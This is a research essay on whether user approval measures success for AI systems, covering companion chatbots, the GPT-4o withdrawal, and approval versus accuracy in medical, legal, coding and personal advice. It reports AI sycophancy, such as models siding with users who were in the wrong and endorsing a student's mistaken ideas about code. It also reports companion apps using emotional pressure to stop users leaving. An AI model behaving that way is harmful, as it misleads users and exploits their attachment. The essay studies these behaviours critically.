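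*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a field study that found a gap between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each of them. The system chose posts by predicting engagement, such as replies or time spent looking. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

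Overall, participants rated the posts chosen by Twitter's ranking system slightly higher than those in the comparison set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political posts it chose lower, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the system made people spend more time on the site. Given these ratings, the extra time was poor evidence that people wanted the political posts they were getting. Participants answered as they read, so the study doesn't show what they would have endorsed a week later.

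### Which approval could settle success

In entertainment, the user's own approval of the experience could constitute success, if they still endorse it afterwards. A critic's low opinion of the cat limerick doesn't count against it, because the user didn't ask for a good poem. A fifth hour of cliffhangers isn't a success if the user later wishes they had skipped it, even if they eagerly asked for each chapter. The same gap between wanting an experience and liking it can arise with AI companions.

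The later verdict should come after the initial excitement has passed but before the user's taste has changed. It matters more when the entertainment took more of the user's time. The laugh is nearly all that matters for a limerick that takes ten seconds to read, but a user who spends a month of evenings on a serial also wants to be glad of having spent the time that way.

When people look back on an evening and ask themselves how much they laughed, their answer is only evidence of how enjoyable the evening was, since they can misremember it. But when they ask whether they are glad to have spent the evening that way, they are making a new judgment about the experience, and nobody else is in a better position to make it.

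Even approval of this kind doesn't measure the effect on other people. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed made up of the ten posts each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the feed Twitter's system chose, but mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. The proportion of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. The simulation drew on only about twenty posts per user, so a larger pool might have produced a less hostile feed. Still, people can sincerely endorse entertainment that hurts someone else, such as an office joke that mocks a colleague.

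A user's enjoyment also doesn't show whether many users are getting similar work. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) cites research in which AI poetry was less varied than human poetry in several respects, including meaning. Marco and colleagues cite a finding that training models on human preferences lowered a measure of the models' originality by about 30%. A million parents could each be right that their child loved a story, yet have no way of knowing that the other children had heard almost the same one.

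## Whether a satisfied user of an AI companion has been well served

A widowed bus driver talks to a chatbot for half an hour every evening. It remembers his grandchildren's names, asks about his bad knee and tells him it enjoys his stories. He says he feels less alone, and he would give every conversation a thumbs-up. Some people would say the chatbot has given him everything company is supposed to provide. Others think that nobody is there to keep him company, so he is missing something even though he is satisfied.

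*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, in which 33% had turned to AI for company, conversation or emotional support within the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Those who did mostly used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Far fewer used AI companions, apps such as Replika and Character.AI that companies market as friends, partners or characters to talk to.

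### The experience machine

The best-known argument that a satisfied person can still be missing something comes from Robert Nozick's 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick imagines a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug in, because they want to do these things and not just feel as if they were doing them. If he is right, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels to the person living it.

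Unlike the person in the machine, the bus driver knows he is talking to a chatbot, and the grandchildren he describes are real. But part of his comfort may come from a sense that someone cares about his knee. If today's chatbots feel nothing, as most people assume, he feels cared for although nobody cares, and to that extent he resembles the person in the machine.

Hedonists reply that if the company feels as good, nothing is missing. They can explain the reluctance to plug in without supposing that reality matters in itself. People may worry that the machine will break down, feel guilty about leaving their families, or prefer the life they are used to. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their life outside it, nearly half chose to stay. This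 suggests that familiarity explains some of the reluctance, but it doesn't explain why the others would give up a familiar life for an unknown one.

A hedonist can still find fault with the driver's AI companion. If the driver stops going to his bowls club because the chatbot is easier company, he may enjoy the year less overall, even though he enjoyed each evening. So a hedonist also needs to know what happens over months, which a thumbs-up doesn't record.

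### What Aristotle requires of a friend

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on good character. Business partners may be friends because they are useful to each other, and drinking companions because they amuse each other. Such friendships tend to end when the benefit does. In the best kind, which Aristotle thinks is rare and slow to develop, each person values the other for who they are.

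Aristotle thinks that friends of any kind wish each other well and know that they do. People are fond of wine, he says, but it would be absurd to wish a bottle well, and at most they hope it keeps so that they can drink it. A chatbot with no feelings can be useful and pleasant, which is much of what people get from the lesser kinds of friendship. But it has no goodwill towards its user, so by Aristotle's standard it can't be even a lesser kind of friend.

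Whether this makes the driver worse off depends on the theory of well-being. On an objective list theory that includes friendship, he could be content and still lack something good. On a desire theory, he has what he wants if he wants only lively conversation, but if he wants someone to care about him, that desire is unfulfilled even when he feels that the chatbot cares.

Aristotle adds that friendship seems to lie more in loving than in being loved, and points to the pleasure mothers take in loving their children. The chatbot can ask the driver how he slept, but he can't do anything to benefit it, as he did for his wife when he brought her tea every morning.

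### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one of the largest trials of how relationships with AI companions affect people. They started from psychologists' distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have more of it. The two usually go together, but not always, as when a gambler keeps returning to a slot machine that is no longer much fun.

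To vary how much an AI behaved like a friend, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. The researchers collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or taking a personal interest in the user, and the other stayed formal. They then trained a single list of numbers, *v*, to add to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta:

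steered activations = original activations + λ*v*

The model was warmest and most sociable with λ at +1, normal at 0, and cold and businesslike at −1. Prompting it to be friendly would have given the researchers less precise control, and participants could have undone the effect by asking the model to change its manner.

The researchers randomly assigned each of the 2,028 participants in the main trial a model at one of five settings, from −1 to +1, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

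In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking models more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm models and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. They did not rate the warm models as significantly more helpful, and they preferred a moderately warm model to the warmest one.

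Each week participants also rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the warm models, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Participants also felt less and less understood by the AI over the month.

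Excitement also fades in a good marriage while attachment grows, so this pattern needn't be a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues are concerned because they found no lasting benefit alongside the attachment. Talking to a warm model left people in a slightly better mood than talking to a cold one, by 2.5 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups did not differ discernibly in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The results are consistent with an average benefit of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would be small.

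That comparison is between warm and cold AI, so it doesn't show whether either was better than no AI. The single-session group provides a little evidence on this, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. People who had discussed emotional matters for a month had about the same emotional health as people who had done so once. Those who had argued about policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had done so once. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations may have led people to miss an opportunity without harming them directly.

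The researchers also worked out whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month, using separation distress to measure wanting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell fit the pattern of the gambler, and Kirk and colleagues describe this as a signal of dependency forming. That figure includes people who talked to cold models, and it counts even small declines in liking because the classification depends only on the direction of change. Warmth did make the pattern more common, with about one additional case for every 23 people who got a warm model instead of a cold one. When the researchers compared people who discussed emotions with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one, the difference was one additional case for every 11 people.

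The trial has other limits. It used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models even in 2025. The participants came from the general population and were paid to talk to a model they hadn't chosen. A lonely person who picks a companion might benefit more or become more dependent. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so friendliness may not explain all the differences.

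### Comfort after a conversation

Other researchers have found clear benefits, mostly by asking people how they feel straight afterwards. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who discussed topics such as gratitude, regret and depression with a chatbot and 193 people who wrote about the same topics in a journal. The chatbot users were happier afterwards than the journal writers on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for the most painful ones. The chatbot tended to match people's mood while staying somewhat more cheerful, and when the topic was negative, people's messages became more positive as the conversation went on. Each conversation lasted about five minutes and each journal entry took about one, so some of the benefit may have come from spending longer on the subject.

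*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after fifteen minutes of different activities. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who talked to an AI companion and by about as much among those who talked to another person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who sat alone doing nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, partly because the researchers excluded about half of the participants, most of them for misreading one question about the survey. The results were similar when the researchers included them.

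In a second experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week. Their loneliness fell by about 6 points on average during each day's conversation. But over the week, loneliness declined at a similar rate in a comparison group that only filled in a daily questionnaire. The companion therefore gave people relief each day, but the experiment doesn't show that the relief accumulated.

A third experiment helps explain why companions comfort people. De Freitas and colleagues instructed the same model to act as either a caring companion or an emotionless assistant. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant. Users of the companion also felt much more "heard" (71 out of 100, against 25), and feeling heard accounted for much of the difference in loneliness. A hedonist can count this as a success because feeling heard did people good, while someone persuaded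 by Nozick will notice that the benefit came from seeming to have a listener.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Longer trials have mostly found less of an effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. Neither the use of text or voice nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion analysis of over three million conversations, found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional content. An average across all users could therefore hide large effects on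 a few.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested whether three weeks with a companion would help or harm people's relationships. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with the companion or played word games every day, and the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is some evidence that companions are not addictive by nature.

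*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can stand in for a person. First-year university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive bot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence diary entry each day. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News, 2026) reports that 296 students took part and that only those who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam did improve students' mood compared with keeping the diary. A company that asked them how they felt after each chat would have seen that improvement but missed that they were no less lonely.

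Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students were more likely to return the kindness when talking to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, because this makes them feel that they matter. The trial didn't test this explanation separately, but it is close to Aristotle's point about loving and being loved. The psychologist Nicholas Epley similarly argued in Fortune (2026) that a conversation with a chatbot lacks the sense of being known by another person. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, cautioned that students have plenty of people to meet, and that companions might do more for isolated older people. The bus driver is closer to that group than to the students.

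A better result came from Flourish, an app that encourages people to seek each other out. Its chatbot recommends activities such as paying someone a compliment. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the app to some of 486 American students for six weeks while the rest waited. Students with the app reported more positive feelings and a steeper drop in loneliness, but no significant change in depression or anxiety. The effects were small, the comparison group had no alternative activity, and several of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish or hold shares in it. If the benefit is real, it may have come largely from the students' contact with other people.

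Evidence about still longer use is only correlational. A study reported by 404 Media followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked heavier chatbot use to greater loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Many companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their makers profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps reply when a user says goodbye, using a language model to play the user in 1,200 short conversations. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others hinted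 at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies, though the lead researcher advises and holds shares in the company behind it.

The researchers then tested these replies on people. After fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie, 1,161 American adults sent a farewell and got one of six responses. Those who got a polite goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. When Jessie replied that it wanted to say one more thing, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent about fifteen times as many messages. A plea that began "I exist solely for you, remember?" kept people for 42 seconds.

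Curiosity explained why people stayed after the teasing message. After the other messages, anger led people to write more, often to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, and one reassured Jessie that it had been "more than enough". A company that counted these extra minutes as approval would be counting users' attempts to leave. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app, so a company that uses them may lose customers later.

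### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. OpenAI had withdrawn a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that April. Thousands of people protested the removal, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

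*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. Many users objected most to losing the choice, and one compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

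OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With hundreds of millions of users on the service, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The company also said that the protests had led it to improve the personality of later models and let users adjust their warmth. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust".

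For someone who thinks approval determines success, the protests are strong evidence that GPT-4o was succeeding. Many of these users had used it for months, understood that it was software and had now tried GPT-5. Their judgment is much closer to informed and delayed approval than a rating of a single reply is. On this view, OpenAI took away something that worked, and GPT-5's better performance on other tasks did not make up for the loss to people who had wanted company.

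Someone who treats approval as evidence of success can accept that the grief was sincere and still question whether it shows that users benefited. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people grew sadder about parting from the AI even as they felt less understood by it, so distress at losing a companion may show attachment more than benefit. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. If so, the model partly caused the protests. But the distress also mattered in itself. Removing a companion overnight can hurt people even if the companion never did them any good, which is a reason to give them notice.

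If the answer depends on the task, the complaints should be judged separately. A novelist who preferred GPT-4o's prose for their own pleasure was the authority on what pleased them, but someone who used it in place of a therapist could be wrong about whether it was helping. The complaint about choice is different again, because people can be entitled to choose their companions and still choose badly.

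### Which approval could count

An AI companion should be judged as entertainment when the user only wants a pleasant evening. If a user wants to argue about football with a companion that can cite every result since 1960, he can say whether he had a good time, and a philosopher who finds the arrangement sad has no grounds for calling it a failure. As with a detective serial, though, it has served him well only if he is also glad later that he spent his evenings that way.

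People who want to be less lonely are asking for more than a pleasant evening, but their own reports of how lonely they feel still carry great weight, because loneliness is a feeling. If the driver says after three months that he is as lonely as ever, his nightly thumbs-ups for the chatbot don't outweigh that. Even an improvement can be hard to interpret. Psychologists define loneliness as a painful gap between the contact people have and the contact they want, so it can shrink because he sees more of his neighbours or because he has stopped wanting to see them. The second would be an adaptive preference, which forms when someone stops wanting what seems out of reach.

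If the user wants a friend, his approval can't settle whether he has been well served, because a friend has to wish him well and his feelings can't make that true. His approval can at least show whether he minds, but only if he knows that training produced the chatbot's affectionate manner, that its maker may profit from long conversations, and how much less he now sees of other people. A warm companion can make it harder to keep the first fact in mind. After four weeks, participants in a study by Kirk and colleagues who had talked to a warm model scored 5 points higher out of 100 on belief that AI is really conscious than those who had talked to a cold one.

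The timing of delayed approval matters too. While he is using the companion every night, his answer may reflect wanting more than liking, and if the company has just withdrawn it, he may be answering out of grief. A better time to ask would be after a few weeks away, perhaps on a long visit to his daughter. He might find that he hardly missed it, or he might look forward to telling it about the trip while knowing exactly what it is. In the second case it would be hard to argue that the companion had served him badly, even though he would still not have a friend in Aristotle's sense.

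## How well approval tracks success in medicine, law, code and personal advice

Medicine, law and code have standards that don't depend on whether the user liked the answer, so researchers can measure approval and success separately and compare them. A doctor, for example, can check what a chatbot tells a bus driver about his bad knee. Personal advice is harder to study because the user sets part of the standard. If the bus driver asks for help with loneliness, only he can say how lonely he feels.

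How well approval tracks success depends on how much more often users approve of good answers than bad ones, which a high approval rate alone doesn't show. Suppose 70% of an assistant's answers about drugs are right, and users approve of 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 72% chance of being right, barely above the 70% for all answers. If users approved of only 20% of the wrong answers, the chance would be 91%.

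Few studies measure everything this calculation needs. Some record what people thought of an answer but don't check what resulted from it. Others check the result but collect less information about what people thought.

### Medicine

A medical answer succeeds if it leads the patient to the right care. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots against that standard in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten cases that might arise at home and revised them until they agreed where the best course of action for each fell on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that someone in each case should consider.

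The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned some participants to consult one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

When the models worked from the full cases without human help, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. Compared with these users, the comparison group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

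The trial also gives a rough measure of how well people's acceptance of a suggestion tracked its accuracy. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants then put forward an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the lists. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%. The comparison isn't exact, since some participants may have added conditions the model never mentioned, but it suggests that a user's acceptance of a suggestion was little extra evidence that it was correct.

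Participants also left out information the model needed. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of it, and in seven of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Elsewhere in the data, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. The second person had no way to tell that the answer was wrong, and may have been relieved by it.

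These results come from written cases, and someone with a real headache might ask more questions. The models are also old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether their users will do better too. Much of the information was lost in the exchange between the person and the model, so a model that asks better questions might help more than one that knows more medicine.

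*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), an American experiment by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, tested approval of inaccurate answers more directly. It had 300 people rate answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfying as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the inaccurate advice. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, so their approval was some evidence of accuracy, but it did little to distinguish doctors' answers from inaccurate AI ones.

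One reason may be that patients can judge a doctor's manner much more easily than the doctor's competence. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, while the experts scored 1.22. But on five objective measures of clinical competence, the strongest specialised medical model averaged 37 percentage points below the experts and 27 below the trainees. The best models also beat the experts on ratings of diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. Still, a patient's impression of warmth would be a poor guide to the objective scores.

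### Law

Legal advice succeeds if it describes the law correctly and would hold up if the other side challenged it. A client may never find out whether the advice succeeded, because most disagreements never reach a court.

Schneiders and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments on legal advice with 288 lay people in total. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know who had written it, and about equally willing when they did. In the last experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart and did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

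The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether the advice was sound, so they don't show that people preferred worse advice. But lay readers usually can't check a point of law, so something other than the soundness of the advice probably influenced them. The model's answers were shorter than the lawyers' and used more complex language, which may have sounded more expert.

Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord can keep a deposit, and the assistant says fourteen days. The exact figure is reassuring, but it is useless if it comes from another country's law. One chatbot in the British medical trial similarly recommended calling the Australian emergency number. Most people in Britain would notice that mistake because they know to dial 999, but very few know the time limits in tenancy law.

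To find out how well approval tracks success in law, researchers would need lawyers to grade the same answers that lay people rate. They would also need to include some bad answers on purpose, because if every answer is sound, even a reader with no judgment will approve only of sound ones.

### Code

A program succeeds if it does what it is supposed to do, and a developer can often test that within minutes. Approval may therefore be more reliable for code than for medicine, law or personal advice, provided the user knows what to test.

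*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two programs for training a prediction model, using a different chatbot for each. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. One chatbot tended to endorse the student's mistaken ideas about what was wrong, while the other corrected them. The two were designed to behave alike when the student had no mistaken ideas.

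One of the tasks shows how a user can see a program's results and still be misled. The program was supposed to identify people with high incomes, but its data contained ten low earners for every high earner. A model that labelled everyone a low earner would be right 91% of the time without identifying any high earners, and a novice who looked only at overall accuracy could be very pleased with it.

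Students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot and corrected fewer of their misconceptions. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the chatbot that corrected them. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. With only 24 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings, though the difference in performance was large enough to detect.

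Experienced developers can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. In July 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial with 16 developers who knew their projects well. Each of the 246 real tasks was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

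These developers could judge whether the code worked, but they misjudged how long it would have taken them to write it without help, which nobody can observe for the same task. A developer may also prefer to work with AI because it is less tiring, and that may be worth the extra time. In that case, the developer has good reason to be satisfied despite being wrong about the speed.

METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025, and by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, while new recruits were 4% faster. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks were likely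 to be those where AI helped most.

The developers' enthusiasm therefore made it harder to measure how well the tools worked. That enthusiasm is better justified now than it was in early 2025 because the tools have improved. But nothing in the results suggests that developers got better at judging how much time they were saving, so they might be just as pleased with a slower tool.

### Personal advice

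Suppose a woman has quarrelled with her brother over who should look after their father, and she asks an assistant whether she should apologise. Only she can say whether she wants to be close to her brother again and how much pride she would give up for it. But the cost of a care home and what her brother meant by not returning her call are matters of fact, though neither she nor the assistant can be sure what he meant. And if she treated him badly, she owes him an apology whether or not she feels like giving one.

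Her approval is therefore the goal itself for one part of the advice and only evidence of success for the rest. The best-known study of approval in such cases is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). It first measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do.

The models answered 3,027 general questions about personal matters, which Reddit users or advice columnists had also answered. They then judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had found the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o praised their intention to clean up. A third set contained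 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as deceit or forgery, and the models endorsed 47% of those on which they took a clear position.

The paper's summary figure is that AI endorsed users "49% more often than humans". Headlines repeated it, including Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2026) *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*. The figure is a difference in percentage points, so the relative gap is much larger than 49%. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying rates for the general questions. Humans endorsed the user in 39% of cases, and the models in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as humans did, a gap of 48 points.

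The Decoder also reports the gap in percentage points, from 38 for the least agreeable model to 55 for the most agreeable. Stanford University (2026) applies the 49% to the general questions and the Reddit posts together, where the gaps were 48 and 51 points. For the Reddit posts, the 49% can only mean percentage points, because the way the researchers chose the posts made the human rate zero, and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

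These rates exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user. Most replies fell into this group, including 68.5% of the human replies to the general questions. When the researchers included them, nine of the eleven models still explicitly endorsed users more often than humans did, and the other two did so slightly less often.

### Agreement in a quarrel

The researchers then tested how agreement affects people in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined having written one of four Reddit posts. One poster had announced a pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. The forum had judged all four posters in the wrong. Participants read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum.

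In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much difference the agreeing version made on seven-point scales in the first and third experiments.

| | Imagined quarrels (804 people) | Their own quarrels (800 people) |
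|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

Replies about the imagined quarrels can be judged against an independent standard, although it is only the opinion of a Reddit forum. People gave higher ratings to the reply that agreed with them, which was wrong by that standard. Those who read it also became less willing to put things right. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

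People's own quarrels have no such standard, because the researchers chose ambiguous situations and heard only one side. Some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the versions were assigned at random, so the two groups' quarrels should have been similar on average. The groups reached quite different conclusions about who was in the right, so at least one group must have been misled on average, though the experiment can't show which. It does show that people's ratings depended on whether the chatbot agreed with them.

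The experiments compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones and included none that weighed both sides. A chatbot that criticises everyone is also a bad adviser, so some of the disapproving chatbot's lower ratings may have been deserved. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement.

The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The woman who quarrelled with her brother can't supply his point of view herself. She might find such a reply complete because it would leave out his reasons, much as her own account does.

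Users also can't rely on their sense that an adviser is impartial. When participants described their impressions in their own words, 7% of those with the agreeing chatbot and 8% of those with the disapproving one called it objective or unbiased, which was not a significant difference.

In the remaining experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the replies and told others that an AI had written the same replies. Participants trusted the AI less and rated its replies lower, but the reply that agreed with them swayed them just as much. People can therefore give advice a low rating and still be influenced by it.

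### Advice that challenges the user

In a later experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them").

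People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot affected people much as the validating one did, which suggests that users don't need to ask for validation to get it.

A company that asked participants "Would you use this again?" would therefore choose the validating chatbot, while one that asked "Did you learn anything?" would choose the challenging one. Neither answer would show which chatbot gave better advice. As the students in different kinds of class showed, people can feel they have learned more without having done so. Hall and Hart didn't check whether anyone made a better decision, and each participant had only one conversation. Someone who wants comfort after a terrible day, rather than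 to learn something, may reasonably prefer validation.

Asking people to think about the long term doesn't necessarily make their approval a better guide to success. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. They didn't know that two of the four replies to each post came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They ranked the AI replies above even the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when they judged which advice would do more good in the long run. They also preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

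These raters had no personal stake in the quarrel or the bad habit, so flattery can't easily explain their preference. Their verdicts are better evidence than the ratings of someone who has just been told they are right. But the raters were only predicting long-term benefit, and Kumar and colleagues didn't follow anyone who had tried the advice.

### What happens when people follow the advice

Even following advice, which takes more effort than tapping a thumbs-up, may not show that the advice was good. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o. One group talked for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about lighter subjects such as hobbies. Of those who got personal advice, 75% later reported following it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, the advice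 had brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with the lighter conversations.

The advice may still have worked. Someone who asks how to prepare for a job interview may prepare well and feel no happier three weeks later, because happiness wasn't what they asked for. A single conversation may also have too little influence to change how a person's life is going. But the trial shows that a company can't measure how much good its assistant's advice does people by counting how many of them act on it.

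People also act on such advice when the stakes are high. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 44.1% had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of that group had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey didn't show how those decisions turned out, and some people may have been about to leave anyway.

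### Which mistakes users notice

Delayed approval is often better evidence than an immediate rating, and ratings from Claude's users suggest this is true when a conversation could lead the user astray. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could do so by distorting users' beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or making decisions for them that depended on their values. All three kinds had above-average shares of thumbs-ups.

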